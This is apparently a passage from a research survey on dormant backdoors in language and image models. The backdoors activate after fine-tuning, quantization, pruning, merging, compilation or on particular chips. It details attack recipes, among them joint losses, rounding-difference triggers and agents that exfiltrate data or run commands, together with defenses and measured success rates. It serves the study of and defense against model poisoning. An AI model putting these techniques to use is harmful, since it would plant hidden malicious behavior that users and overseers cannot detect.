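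The behavior also appeared after two kinds of training that the attacker had not simulated. The rate was 12% after preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and 7% to 17% after distillation, which trains it to copy another model's output probabilities.

### Fine-tuning as a switch in image models

The attack by Gloaguen and colleagues is the first that fine-tuning activates in language models, though they present it as the first overall. In *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), the attacker plants an incomplete backdoor for a class that the published image classifier doesn't have, such as a particular person's face. The backdoor activates when a user retrains the classifier for a task that includes that class. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a complete backdoor that the attacker conceals by adjusting mainly the last layers. Users often retrain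 only those layers, which disrupts the concealment.

In *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues simulated the user's fine-tuning much as FAB does, but differentiated through the simulation instead of using FAB's shortcut. They attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and used a faint pattern as an input trigger. The attacker simulated fine-tuning on one image collection, and the user fine-tuned on any of five others. The attack success rate was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% after. It stayed at 94% or higher with every training method they tried, including LoRA.

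The input trigger may explain why this attack is much more reliable than FAB's advertising attack. A user's own images never contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them doesn't teach the model to ignore it. Similarly, adding a keyword to FAB raised its success rate on CodeAlpaca from 11% to 68%.

Seven existing defenses failed to flag the CLIP backdoor. Li and colleagues explain that these defenses rely on the backdoor already being active, so some of them might do better on the fine-tuned model. A later attack, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), also uses fine-tuning to activate a backdoor in pretrained image models.

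### Accidental damage and backdoors that survive

Two other effects can look like a fine-tuning-activated backdoor. The first needs no attacker, because harmless fine-tuning can itself erode a model's safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed this, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found it in their own tests in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. The original Llama-3.2-3B in the table above went from 4.4% to 42.7% on harmful requests after fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca. A user who saw the attacked model reach 89.9% could easily blame the fine-tuning data. Separating the two causes requires a comparison with a clean model that has had the same training. This confusion does not arise for advertising, because the original models almost never mentioned the brand.

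Fine-tuning can also accidentally activate a backdoor meant for other transformations, as Zhan and colleagues found with one of two datasets.

The second effect is that an ordinary backdoor, which already works before the user fine-tunes the model, survives the fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests whether such backdoors survive successive rounds of training on different tasks. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor triggered by the length of the input still worked about 40% of the time after the user retrained the model to classify news.

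### Exposing the behavior before fine-tuning

The most reliable test is to check the model again after fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues report that the harmful behavior appears within a few hundred steps, so a user can look for it early in a long training run.

They also found two tests that take less compute because they need no fine-tuning. When they quantized the advertising version of Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits, the share of answers with the brand name rose from 0.3% to 91.8%. Quantizing to 8 bits had no effect. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the weights raised the share to 99.1%, while a quarter as much noise left it at 0.6%. The 91.8% and 99.1% rates are both higher than any that fine-tuning produced in this model. The released model seems to behave well only when its weights are close to their released values, and any large enough change seems to end that good behavior.

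Noise can therefore activate this behavior, whereas it tends to disable range-based quantization backdoors. Someone who quantizes such a model to 4 bits may also activate the behavior by accident, without ever fine-tuning it. Leaving the noise out of the attacker's training did not prevent either effect. But Gloaguen and colleagues tested only one model and one behavior, and an attacker who knew about these tests might be able to train against them.

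### The 2026 follow-up on agents and defenses

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on larger and newer models. Fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the attacked models' rate of compliance with harmful requests from 3% to 92.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0% to 61.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 0% to 82.5% for OLMo-3-7B. The same training raised the rate for a clean Qwen3-4B from 0.5% to 9.5%, so fine-tuning alone explains little of the increase in the attacked version.

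They also adapted FAB to agents by giving the attacker's program a safe action and a harmful one for each situation, such as sending the user's private data to a third party. After fine-tuning on ordinary tool calls, the rate of harmful actions rose from 1.0% to 98.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 0.3% to 97.3% for Granite-4.2-8B. On a separate benchmark of tasks the attacker had not trained for, the rates rose from about 26% to between 83% and 89%. For two agents that work from screenshots, the rates reached 82% and 88%, but these agents already took harmful actions about 10% of the time before fine-tuning, so a tester might have caught them.

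Their defense, LookAhead, relies on the attacker having to make the released model behave well. Before fine-tuning, the user sends the model a small set of harmful requests, saves its refusals, and has it rewrite each request into a harmless version. At every training step, LookAhead previews the next change to the weights and adds a penalty only if the change would make a saved refusal less likely for the harmful request or more likely for the harmless version.

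Lee and colleagues compared this with four older defenses on the three chat models. The table gives the range of results after fine-tuning:

| Defense | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.5–92.5% | 0.8–4.0% |
| Safety-mix (adds refusals to the training data) | 0–0.5% | 20.0–56.0% |
| Lisa (alternates between refusals and the user's task) | 1.5–6.0% | 6.0–21.2% |
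| SafeDelta (corrects the weights afterward) | 0–4.0% | 14.4–14.8% |
| AsFT (restricts the direction of weight changes) | 19.0–87.0% | 0.4–12.8% |
| LookAhead | 1.0–2.0% | 2.0–7.6% |

Even the simplest defense, adding refusals to the training data, stopped the attack, but it made the models much less useful. AsFT did poorly, partly because it needs a trustworthy reference model and had only the attacker's. LookAhead kept the models' math scores close to those from undefended fine-tuning and took at most 17% longer per step than the other defenses. For the agents, it reduced the average rate of harmful actions from as much as 93.9% to at most 14.2%.

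How well LookAhead works depends on the behavior it saves. When Lee and colleagues replaced half of the saved examples for one screenshot-based agent with harmful ones, the agent's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 49%. The user also has to guess the kind of harm in advance, as with safety-focused calibration for pruning, and the experiments did not include advertising.

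## Backdoors activated by a compiler or by the hardware

Fine-tuning, pruning and quantization all produce new weights, but an attacker can also exploit small differences in how computers do arithmetic, without changing the weights. Two machines that load the same file compute slightly different numbers, and researchers have built models that behave well on one machine and badly on the other. The victim uses an unmodified compiler and an ordinary chip, so only the published model is malicious.

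### Why the same weights give different numbers

A computer keeps a limited number of digits for each value and rounds after every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and the second addition rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. Real formats have the same problem. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has only two or three.

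Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, filled a 100-by-100 matrix with the value 0.01 and had two Nvidia GPUs add up the squares of all 10,000 entries. The exact answer is 1, but an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905. Both chips were working correctly. The results differ because the software uses a multiplication routine suited to each chip's design, and the two routines group the additions differently.

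A compiler can cause such differences on a single chip, because it merges operations to save time. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a compiler turns (0.1*x* + 0.3 − 0.1) / √1.0 into 0.1*x* + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but the computer rounds at different points. Chen, Peng and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers and compared the outputs on 100 test images. The outputs always differed somewhere, but by less than a millionth, and the predicted class never changed.

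In a language model, the differences grow from layer to layer. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B on 23 platforms with chips from Nvidia, Google, Intel, AMD, Amazon, Alibaba and Apple. Only two pairs of platforms consistently produced the same internal values, and both consisted of server processors that cannot compute in bfloat16 directly and simulate it with 32-bit numbers.

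Differences this small rarely change an answer by accident, so the attacker has to make the model very sensitive to them in the chosen situation and keep it stable everywhere else.

### A backdoor that an honest compiler activates

People compile models to make them faster, and often have to compile a model before it will run on a phone. ImpNet needed a malicious compiler, but Chen and colleagues used official, unmodified compilers and changed only the model. Their attack also needs a trigger in the input, a small patch in the corner of an image.

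They split the model in two at its first activation function, a step that typically passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. Near zero, a minute difference decides whether a signal gets through at all. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker designs the patch so that it pushes some outputs of the first part above anything that ordinary images produce.
2. The attacker runs images through the first part before and after compiling it, and looks for a threshold that only triggered images in the compiled version exceed. The attacker then subtracts this threshold from the outputs by adjusting a constant in the model.
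3. The attacker fine-tunes the second part to choose the attacker's class if a signal gets through, and the correct class otherwise.

Suppose one output is at most 3 on ordinary images. On triggered images, it is 5.000000 before compilation and 5.000002 after. The attacker subtracts 5.000001. The result is negative for ordinary images, and for triggered images before compilation, so the activation function outputs zero. After compilation, a triggered image gives 0.000001, which the second part has learned to magnify. One threshold can work for many images, probably because the patch always covers the same pixels and each first-layer output depends on only a small area of the image. The outputs under the patch are then the same whatever the rest of the image shows.

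The fine-tuning loss has the same four aims as Tian and colleagues' loss for pruning, but it uses a compiled first part where theirs uses the pruned model. A compiled model does not provide the gradients that training needs, so Chen and colleagues trained the uncompiled second part on the outputs of the compiled first part.

The tests covered six image classifiers compiled with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the attack success rate was close to chance, at about 10% on ten-class tasks and below 2% on tasks with 100 or 200 classes. After compilation, it was between 96.6% and 100%. The compiled and uncompiled models gave the same prediction on at least 99.9% of ordinary images, and their accuracy was at most 3 percentage points below a clean model's. Four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, gave the uncompiled models scores similar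 to those of clean models.

The threshold was essential for hiding the backdoor. When Chen and colleagues left it out, the attack succeeded about 66% of the time both before and after compilation, so the model had an ordinary backdoor.

An attacker can also target users of a particular compiler. In one model, a backdoor aimed at PyTorch's compiler on a GPU had a success rate of 99.8% with that combination. With the same compiler on a CPU, or with either of the other two compilers, the rate stayed at 10.8%, which is about chance. Some, but not all, of the backdoors that were not aimed at a particular compiler also worked with others. The attack also worked on two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which Chen and colleagues used to classify program code and Yelp reviews. Its success rate rose from at most 19% before compilation to 99% after.

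Fine-tuning the model before compiling it weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. In three networks, its success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with roughly 10%, 10% and 1% expected by chance.

Chen and colleagues also looked for inputs on which compiling an untampered model changes its answer. They took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, adjusted images until the two highest class scores were almost tied, and checked whether compiling the model flipped the answer. They then replaced the least important pixels with random values as long as the flip still happened at least 80% of the time. In 31 of the models, this left a pattern that they call a natural trigger. The name makes these patterns sound more like backdoors than they are. They work because the search has already brought the model to a near tie. They are also fairly large, and an attacker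 who controls that much of an image has easier ways to fool a classifier.

### The same idea in larger language models

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the compiler attack to seven chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The attack again needs both an input trigger and a change in how the computer runs the model.

Most current language models contain gates that play a similar role to the activation function in the image attack. A gate lets a signal through if the gate's own input is positive and mostly blocks it if the input is negative. Wang and colleagues find the layer where normal and optimized execution differ most on triggered prompts. They change some of that layer's gate weights so that the gates' inputs are negative in normal execution and positive in optimized execution. They then fine-tune the later layers to turn this difference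 into a wrong answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, they changed only 2.44% of one layer's gate weights.

The tests covered PyTorch's compiler, CUDA Graphs (which reduces the delay in starting work on a GPU) and 8-bit quantization. The attack's average success rate ranged from 61.7% to 95.4% depending on the type of optimization, and it reached 100% for some combinations of model and task. In the main tests, the model chose between two answers, such as whether or not to make a tool call, and such a choice is easier to flip than a longer text. The strongest of three defenses reduced the success rate to at most 2%.

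### Making two chips disagree about one image

In the attack by Möller and colleagues, the attacker picks an image in advance, and the published model classifies it correctly on one chip and wrongly on another. The attack needs neither a compiler nor a patch. The intended victim is a company that develops on one type of GPU and uses another in production. If the image causes an error in production, engineers who test it on a development machine will see the correct answer.

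In the first step, the attacker moves the model's decision boundary, the line between two classes, right next to the chosen image. Training on a single chip does this by minimizing

α · (*y*₁ − *y*₂) + β · max(0, *y*₀ − *y*ₜ) + γ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the highest and second-highest class scores for the image, *y*ₜ is the score of its original class and *y*₀ is the best score among the other classes. θ and θ₀ are the new and original weights, and α, β and γ are constants. The first term pulls the top two scores toward a tie, the second penalizes the model if another class outscores the original one, and the third keeps the weights close to their original values to avoid affecting other images. In Evans and Tanner's terms, the attacker shrinks the margin for one image until a rounding difference can change its predicted class.

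The second step makes the two chips fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Ordinary training can't do this, because rounding differences provide no useful gradient. The attacker instead generates many slightly different copies of the model, runs each on both chips, and keeps one on which they disagree. Möller and colleagues make the copies in two ways:

- They reorder the weights in two consecutive layers. The result stays the same on paper, but the chip adds the numbers in a different order. In the three-digit example, moving 1.00 from the front of the sum to the back changes the total from 1.00 to 1.01.
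- They flip a few bits in the weights, which changes the values themselves very slightly.

If no copy works, the program starts again from the first step. On a vision transformer (ViT), moving the boundary alone worked in 56% of attempts. The success rate rose to 90% when reordering was added, 94% when bit flips were added instead, and 96% with both.

Möller and colleagues tested three image classifiers on every pairing of five Nvidia GPUs, with 100 randomly chosen images per pair. They report success rates above 94% for all but one combination. The exception was ResNet-18 on two A100s, one of them virtualized, because the two gave bit-for-bit identical results. Some other pairs must also have fallen below 94%, since three of the GPUs averaged 94% across their pairings with 32-bit ViT, with a spread of 6 points. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

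Higher precision gave little protection. Success rates were close to 100% in the two 16-bit formats and only slightly lower in 32 bits, where rounding differences are far smaller.

An attacker may want the wrong answer on one type of chip only, with the correct answer on all the others. This is harder, but it usually worked:

| Only chip with the wrong answer | ViT | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
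| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 64% | 99% | 94% |
| A100 | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| A100, virtualized | 93% | not tested | 94% |
| A40 | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 66% | 96% | 99% |

The attack's success rate fell as the number of chosen images rose. It stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack no longer worked with five. Each image needs its own adjustment of the boundary, and the adjustments interfere with one another. The attack is therefore much narrower than a backdoor that works on any image with a patch. It covers only a few images that the attacker chose before publishing the model, and Möller and colleagues tried it only on image classifiers.

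To find where the disagreement arises, Möller and colleagues ran the first few layers on one chip, copied the intermediate values to the other chip and finished the calculation there. In ViT, most of the difference arose in the first layer. In the other two networks, it built up gradually over many layers. Where the difference arises matters little to the attacker. When they allowed changes only in ViT's first layer, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time, although some pairs of chips compute that layer identically. The attacker only has to move the image close enough to the boundary for differences in other layers to change the answer.

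### What disables a hardware-triggered backdoor

Fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure that Möller and colleagues tried. A single training step on clean images left 5.98% of the backdoors working in ViT, 0.34% in ResNet-18 and none in EfficientNetV2-S. After three steps, at most 0.62% survived in any network. Fine-tuning worked much better here than against the compiler backdoor, probably because the hardware backdoor depends on a near tie that almost any change to the weights will break.

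Adding enough noise to the input also disabled the backdoors. They survived changes of up to about 1,000 times the smallest step the number format can represent, then quickly stopped working. In 32 bits, 1,000 such steps are about 0.0001 for a value near 1, which is far less than one level of brightness in an ordinary image file. A defender could therefore disable the backdoor without visibly changing the picture. The result also suggests that the attacker's image has to reach the model almost unaltered, and that resizing or recompressing it on the way might stop the attack.

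Two routine changes were less dependable. Running a 32-bit model partly in 16 bits left between 10% and 25% of the backdoors working, depending on the network. Processing several images at once, which also changes the order of additions, had no consistent effect. The success rate stayed near 100% in some cases and dropped to about 50%, 20% or zero in others.

### FloatDoor, which works on any prompt

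Loose and colleagues removed the restriction to a few chosen inputs. Their backdoor makes a language model misbehave on one type of hardware whatever the user asks.

The backdoor consists of two LoRA adapters, which the attacker merges into the weights before publishing the model. The first amplifies the rounding differences between platforms into a stable internal signal that identifies the hardware. The second, in the later layers, uses this signal to select the behavior for that hardware. The attacker leaves the earliest layers unchanged because changing their weights could erase the original rounding differences they produce.

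In a first test, the model began each answer with an invisible character that indicated which platform it was running on. The character was correct 92% of the time for an H100 and an H200, two closely related Nvidia chips, and at least 95% of the time for the other four combinations of platforms. In a test of more harmful behavior, Loose and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write insecure code on an A100 and secure code on an H200. On a standard set of difficult programming tasks, the model produced vulnerable code 49.0% of the time on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200. The rate was 11.8% before they added the second adapter. Scores on two general tests changed by less than 2 points.

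Hardware types are not evenly spread across countries and organizations, so Loose and colleagues point out that an attacker could use them to select victims roughly by location or employer. The attacker needs access to the same type of platform as the victims, which is usually easy to rent.

This backdoor is fragile. Pruning 10% of the weights reduced the share of prompts on which both platforms gave the right marker from 100% to zero, with almost no loss of general ability. Running the model in 32 bits had the same effect but is slower. Möller and colleagues built backdoors for 32 bits that did work in that format, but FloatDoor relied on rounding in bfloat16. An attacker might be able to prepare for these countermeasures, but Loose and colleagues did not test this. They also processed one prompt at a time, while a busy server handles many together, so it isn't clear how reliable the attack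 would be in a commercial service.

### Weight2Shell, where a Mac turns tiny numbers into zero

In November 2026, the security company CertiK described a demonstration that depends on a different quirk of computer arithmetic. Some combinations of hardware and software replace bfloat16 values very close to zero, called subnormals, with zero. In a test reported in CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026), researchers doubled 4,096 copies of the number 2⁻¹³⁰ (about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰), some positive and some negative. An A100 returned the correct value every time, while an M5 Max Mac always returned zero.

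The modified model contains a gate that produces a tiny value. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), this value becomes zero on the Mac, so the neuron behind the gate contributes nothing, but it stays nonzero on the A100 and keeps the neuron active. This is a cleaner switch than a difference in rounding, which varies with the input. The value is too small to have an effect by itself, so other weights have to magnify it. Training then makes the model's behavior depend on whether the signal is present.

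CertiK applied this to an agent by first teaching the model to request a tool and then training the gate to suppress the request, two steps that resemble injection and repair. The researchers connected the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with permission to run local commands, and typed "hello Mr Andersen". The signal survived on the A100 and suppressed the request, but it disappeared on the Mac, so the request went through. The weight files on the two machines were identical, and the model contained no check for the device's name.

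The tool call used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. According to Antipov (2026), in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа*, a news report on the Russian site SecurityLab, CertiK used the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for a separate test of refusals. There the roles were reversed, and the harmful version appeared on the A100:

| Test | Model | On the Mac | On the A100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
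| Greeting sent through Codex | Qwen2.5-7B | Calculator opened | Polite reply, no tool call |
| 20 requests that the original model refused | Qwen2.5-14B | Still refused | No refusal wording in any answer |
| 18 further requests | Qwen2.5-14B | Refusal wording in 17 answers | No refusal wording in any answer |

Opening Calculator is harmless, but the same mechanism could request any command the agent has permission to run. Antipov reports that the difference between the machines persisted when CertiK switched to two other engines, MLX-LM and vLLM.

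This account comes from CertiK, which ran the demonstration itself and has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells security services. Both news reports rely on CertiK's account. The arithmetic test is easy for others to repeat, but the evidence about behavior is weaker. The refusal test covered only 38 requests, and an automatic check looked only for typical refusal phrases. An answer without such a phrase may still have been useless to someone who wanted help with a harmful task.

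Making every machine treat subnormals the same way would disable a backdoor that depends only on them. It would not stop the attacks by Chen, Möller, Loose and their colleagues, which rely on ordinary rounding. CertiK advises testing the model on the hardware and software that will run it, and retesting whenever either changes.

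## One released model that many transformations activate

An attacker who prepares a model for one transformation reaches only the users who apply that transformation. In *All-in-One* (October 2026), Zhan and colleagues trained models that each turn harmful when a user does any one of four things to them, which are quantizing, pruning, removing some layers or merging with another model. Merging combines the weights of several models, usually fine-tuned from the same base model, to combine their skills without further training. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted over 160 merged models derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone.

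### Why earlier attacks could not be combined

The earlier attacks interfere with each other. A range-based quantization attack has to keep every weight close to its harmful value, but the repair in the pruning attack of Egashira and colleagues moves the low-scoring weights freely. Many of those weights would then round to different values, so the repair would survive quantization. Outlier injection doesn't need ranges, but it still depends on how rounding works.

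An attack on one transformation also does not carry over to another. Zhan and colleagues reproduced two earlier attacks. A model with injected outliers showed the attacker's behavior 96% of the time after NF4 quantization, but only 1% of the time after Wanda pruning removed 20% of the weights. For a model built for pruning, the rates were 8% after NF4 and 67% after Wanda.

### One loss for every transformation

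The new attack returns to joint training, which Hong, Tian and their colleagues had used on image classifiers in 2021. It minimizes

*L*_good(θ) + Σ λ_T · *L*_harm(*T*(θ))

Here θ denotes the released weights and *T*(θ) denotes those weights after transformation *T*. The first loss is small when the released model behaves well, and the second is small when the transformed model behaves badly. The constants λ_T set how much each transformation counts.

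Running every real quantizer and pruner during training would take far too long, and rounding provides no useful gradient. The attacker's program therefore replaces each family of transformations with a cheap random change to the weights:

- For quantization, it adds random noise, scaled to the typical size of the weights in each layer. The rounding errors of four quantizers, including GPTQ and a k-quant, closely followed a bell curve.
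- For unstructured pruning, it sets the smallest weights to zero and varies how many. In the layers that Zhan and colleagues examined, at least 91% of the weights that Wanda or SparseGPT would delete were ones that magnitude pruning would delete too.
- For layer removal, it skips randomly chosen layers, because the attacker can't predict which ones a user's tool will pick.
- For merging, it shrinks the attacker's own changes to the base model and adds noise to represent the unknown partner.

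Suppose a weight is 0.31 in the base model, 0.35 in the attacker's model and 0.29 in the partner. An equal merge adds half of each change to the base, 0.02 and −0.01, and gives 0.32. In general, if the attacker's model has a share α in the merge, merging changes the released weights by

−(1 − α) · Δ₁ + (1 − α) · Δ₂

where Δ₁ is the attacker's change to the base model and Δ₂ is the partner's. The attacker knows Δ₁ and can simulate the first term for any α. The noise stands in for the second.

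When the program adjusts the released weights, it treats each simulated change as fixed, the same shortcut that made simulated fine-tuning computationally feasible in FAB. Unlike the 2024 quantization attack, this method does not guarantee that the harmful behavior will appear.

### Results for 13 transformations

Zhan and colleagues attacked four chat models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. They built a separate version for each of three behaviors: complying with harmful requests ("jailbreak"), mentioning McDonald's, and answering in Chinese when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. With 13 transformations for each of the 12 attacked models, this gave 156 settings. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

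| Version | Jailbreak | Brand name | Chinese, with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacked, as released | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| NF4 | 76% | 97% | 95% |
| FP4 | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 45% | 17% | 95% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 53% | 86% | 89% |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 11% | 92% | 78% |
| Magnitude pruning, 20% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Wanda, 20% | 94% | 47% | 46% |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 83% | 15% | 71% |
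| ShortGPT, three layers removed | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| LaCo, three layers removed | 80% | 5% | 8% |
| Merging by Task Arithmetic | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Merging by TIES | 97% | 46% | 97% |
| Merging by DARE | 93% | 99% | 96% |

ShortGPT deletes the layers that score lowest for influence, and LaCo fuses neighboring layers into one. Task Arithmetic merges fine-tuned models by adding their weight changes to the base model. TIES keeps only the largest changes and averages those that agree in sign. DARE drops a random part of each model's changes and scales up the rest.

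Across all four models, the success rate exceeded 20%, a low threshold, in 137 of the 156 settings and reached 50% in about two-thirds of them. FP4, magnitude pruning and Task Arithmetic activated the behavior at least 89% of the time in all 12 attacked models. GGUF rates varied much more, from 10% to 95%. The jailbroken Llama complied with 96% of harmful requests after FP4 but only 11% after Q4_K_M, although both formats use about 4 bits. The jailbreak figures include every answer that is not a refusal, so some of those answers may have been of little use.

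Layer removal accounted for 10 of the 19 failures, all involving the brand name or the Chinese answers. The jailbreak worked at least 65% of the time after layer removal in every model, perhaps because removing layers can also damage the safety training that the attacker wants to defeat. *Mind Your Heart* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack on image classifiers that also exploits changes to a network's depth. The attacker poisons a classifier's early layers, and the backdoor activates when a user converts the classifier into a multi-exit network, which can give an answer before the input has passed through every layer.

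Before any transformation, the attacked models looked about as safe as the originals. The highest rate was 13%, for the jailbreak version of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 11% for the original. The attack did reduce general ability. Across five standard tests, Llama kept about 91% of its original performance on average in the jailbreak and trigger versions, and all of it in the advertising version. The trigger version lost more in programming, where its score fell from 63.4% to 47.6%. Someone who compared it with the original would notice the drop, but might take it for an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning.

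### A backdoor that needs both a transformation and a phrase

In the third scenario, the model answers in Chinese only if someone has transformed it and the prompt contains the words "In arcane parlance". Both conditions must hold, as in the image attack of Ma and colleagues. The Chinese answers are a harmless stand-in for whatever behavior an attacker might want the phrase to trigger.

Without the phrase, the attacked Llama answered in Chinese at most 2% of the time after every transformation. The phrase controlled the behavior less reliably in other models. After AWQ, Phi-4-mini answered in Chinese 54% of the time with the phrase and 45% of the time without it, which any English-speaking user would quickly notice.

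### How much the user's settings matter

Zhan and colleagues varied the user's settings for the advertising version of Llama:

| User's choice | Success rates |
| --- | --- |
| Calibration text for 4-bit GPTQ | C4: 16%; Dolly: 82%; WikiText: 94%; Pile: 95% |
| Bits per weight in GPTQ | 2 bits: 59%; 3 bits: 99%; 4 bits: 16%; 8 bits: 3% |
| Share of weights removed by Wanda | 10%: 2%; 20%: 47%; 30%: 98%; 50%: 98% |
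| Attacked model's share in a merge | 20%: 100%; 40%: 100%; 60%: 77%; 80%: 61% |

Two people who quantize the same model with 4-bit GPTQ can get very different results if they use different calibration text. The main experiments used C4, a collection of web text, which was the least favorable choice for the attacker. It isn't clear why C4 gave so much protection with GPTQ, and it gave no particular protection with the pruning method Wanda, where the attack's success rate ranged from 27% to 65% depending on the calibration text.

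In merging, the attack works better when the attacked model contributes less, because a merge dominated by that model stays close to the released weights, which the attacker trained to behave well. The choice of partner mattered little, with success rates between 90% and 99% for four other Llama models.

The attack works poorly with 8-bit quantization, presumably because such fine rounding changes the weights too little. When the attack started from a model with injected outliers, its success rate rose from 15% to 78% for 8-bit integers and from 17% to 94% for 4-bit GPTQ, but fell from 100% to 43% for Task Arithmetic. An attacker may therefore have to accept a lower success rate on one transformation to get a higher one on another.

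### Attacks built only for merging

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that merging several harmless-looking models, including language models, can produce a backdoored one. Merging raised the attack success rates from chance level to nearly 100%. Zhan and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no earlier attack of this kind on merged language models.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, split the harmful change between two models. For example, if lowering one weight by 1 would disable refusals, the attacker could lower it by 5 in one model and raise it by 3 in the other, so that averaging the two lowers it by 1. The attacker chooses the actual changes so that each model still refuses harmful requests by itself. After merging, the models gave harmful answers to 72% to 85% of requests, compared with 2% to 24% for merges of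 unaltered models. The change was not fully hidden before merging, when the two altered Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to 26% and 29% of requests, up from 3% and 8%.

Both attacks work only if every model the victim merges comes from the attacker. SMOKE, an attack by Chen and colleagues, needs only one malicious model and a trigger phrase. Training searches for the simulated merge partner that would best suppress the backdoor, then adjusts the malicious model so that the backdoor works even after merging with that partner. Chen and colleagues tested SMOKE on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B. The released models refused every harmful request, with or without the phrase. After being merged with one or two ordinary models, they failed to refuse 86% to 96% of harmful requests that included the phrase. The rates were 72% to 86% under a stricter judge that counted only substantive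 harmful answers.

Without the search, the success rate on merged Llama models was at most 12.5%. Zhan and colleagues succeeded with plain noise instead, probably because they also trained on scaled-down versions of their own weight changes. In most of SMOKE's tests, the merge kept the attacker's changes at full strength. When Chen and colleagues weighted all the models equally instead, the success rate was 92% with two models, 17% with four and 0% with six.

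### General sensitivity or separate switches

Zhan and colleagues suggest that their attack teaches the model a general sensitivity to changes in its weights. As evidence, they tested the advertising version of Llama with six methods they had not trained for. Three were low-rank methods, which activated the behavior 96% to 99% of the time without the specific training for low-rank compression that Evans and Tanner used. BitDelta, which stores a fine-tuned model's changes in one bit per weight, activated it 98% of the time, and SliceGPT, which removes rows and columns from the weight matrices, 99%. LLM-Pruner, which removes connected groups of weights, activated it only 15% of the time.

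Fine-tuning also activated the attack. After 100 training steps on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the advertising rate was 71%, and it was still 46% after 1,500 steps. The version with the trigger phrase reached 93% and fell only to 88%. On CodeAlpaca, advertising never appeared, and the Chinese answers peaked at 14% before disappearing. Training on CodeAlpaca probably removes the planted behavior, as training on Alpaca did with FAB, whereas Wikipedia articles change the weights without giving the model examples of how to answer requests.

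The ablation points the other way. Zhan and colleagues trained four more advertising models, each with only one of the simulated changes:

| Trained with | Released | NF4 | Wanda | ShortGPT | Task Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise only | 0% | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small weights masked only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Layers skipped only | 5% | 26% | 20% | 74% | 2% |
| Merging simulated only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
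| All four | 1% | 97% | 47% | 5% | 100% |

Three of the four models responded only to the transformation they were trained for, which suggests that the triggers are separate. If the models were sensitive to any change, the one trained with noise should have responded to pruning at least occasionally. The fourth model, trained with skipped layers, also responded to quantization and pruning. When one model was trained for all four transformations, the response rate for layer removal fell from 74% to 5%. Zhan and colleagues had given layer removal less weight in the loss because that term was less stable during training.

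SMOKE gives mixed evidence as well. Chen and colleagues prove that if merging can move the weights by at most ρ, a dormant model must lie within ρ of the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior. But the boundary needs to be that close in only one direction. In their tests, quantizing the attacked Llama to 8 bits activated the backdoor, with a success rate of 92% with the phrase and 73% without it, while brief fine-tuning on ordinary instructions did not activate it. Fine-tuning the attacked Qwen model on refusals raised the backdoor's success rate with the phrase from zero to 96%, the opposite of what a defender would expect. Pruning 10% of the Qwen model's weights left it safe, even after a later merge.

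The size of a change matters, since 8-bit GPTQ and 10% pruning barely activated the advertising model. But size alone does not explain the results, because removing three whole layers had little effect on the same model. Evans and Tanner also estimated that altering one of Phi-2's answers takes a smaller change in the later layers than in the earlier ones. Most plausibly, each simulated change trains the model to respond to a particular kind of disturbance, and training on several kinds at once makes it respond to many others by accident. Running the low-rank methods and the WikiText fine-tuning on the four single-change models would test this, but Zhan and colleagues did not report doing so.

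## Defenses against quantization-activated backdoors

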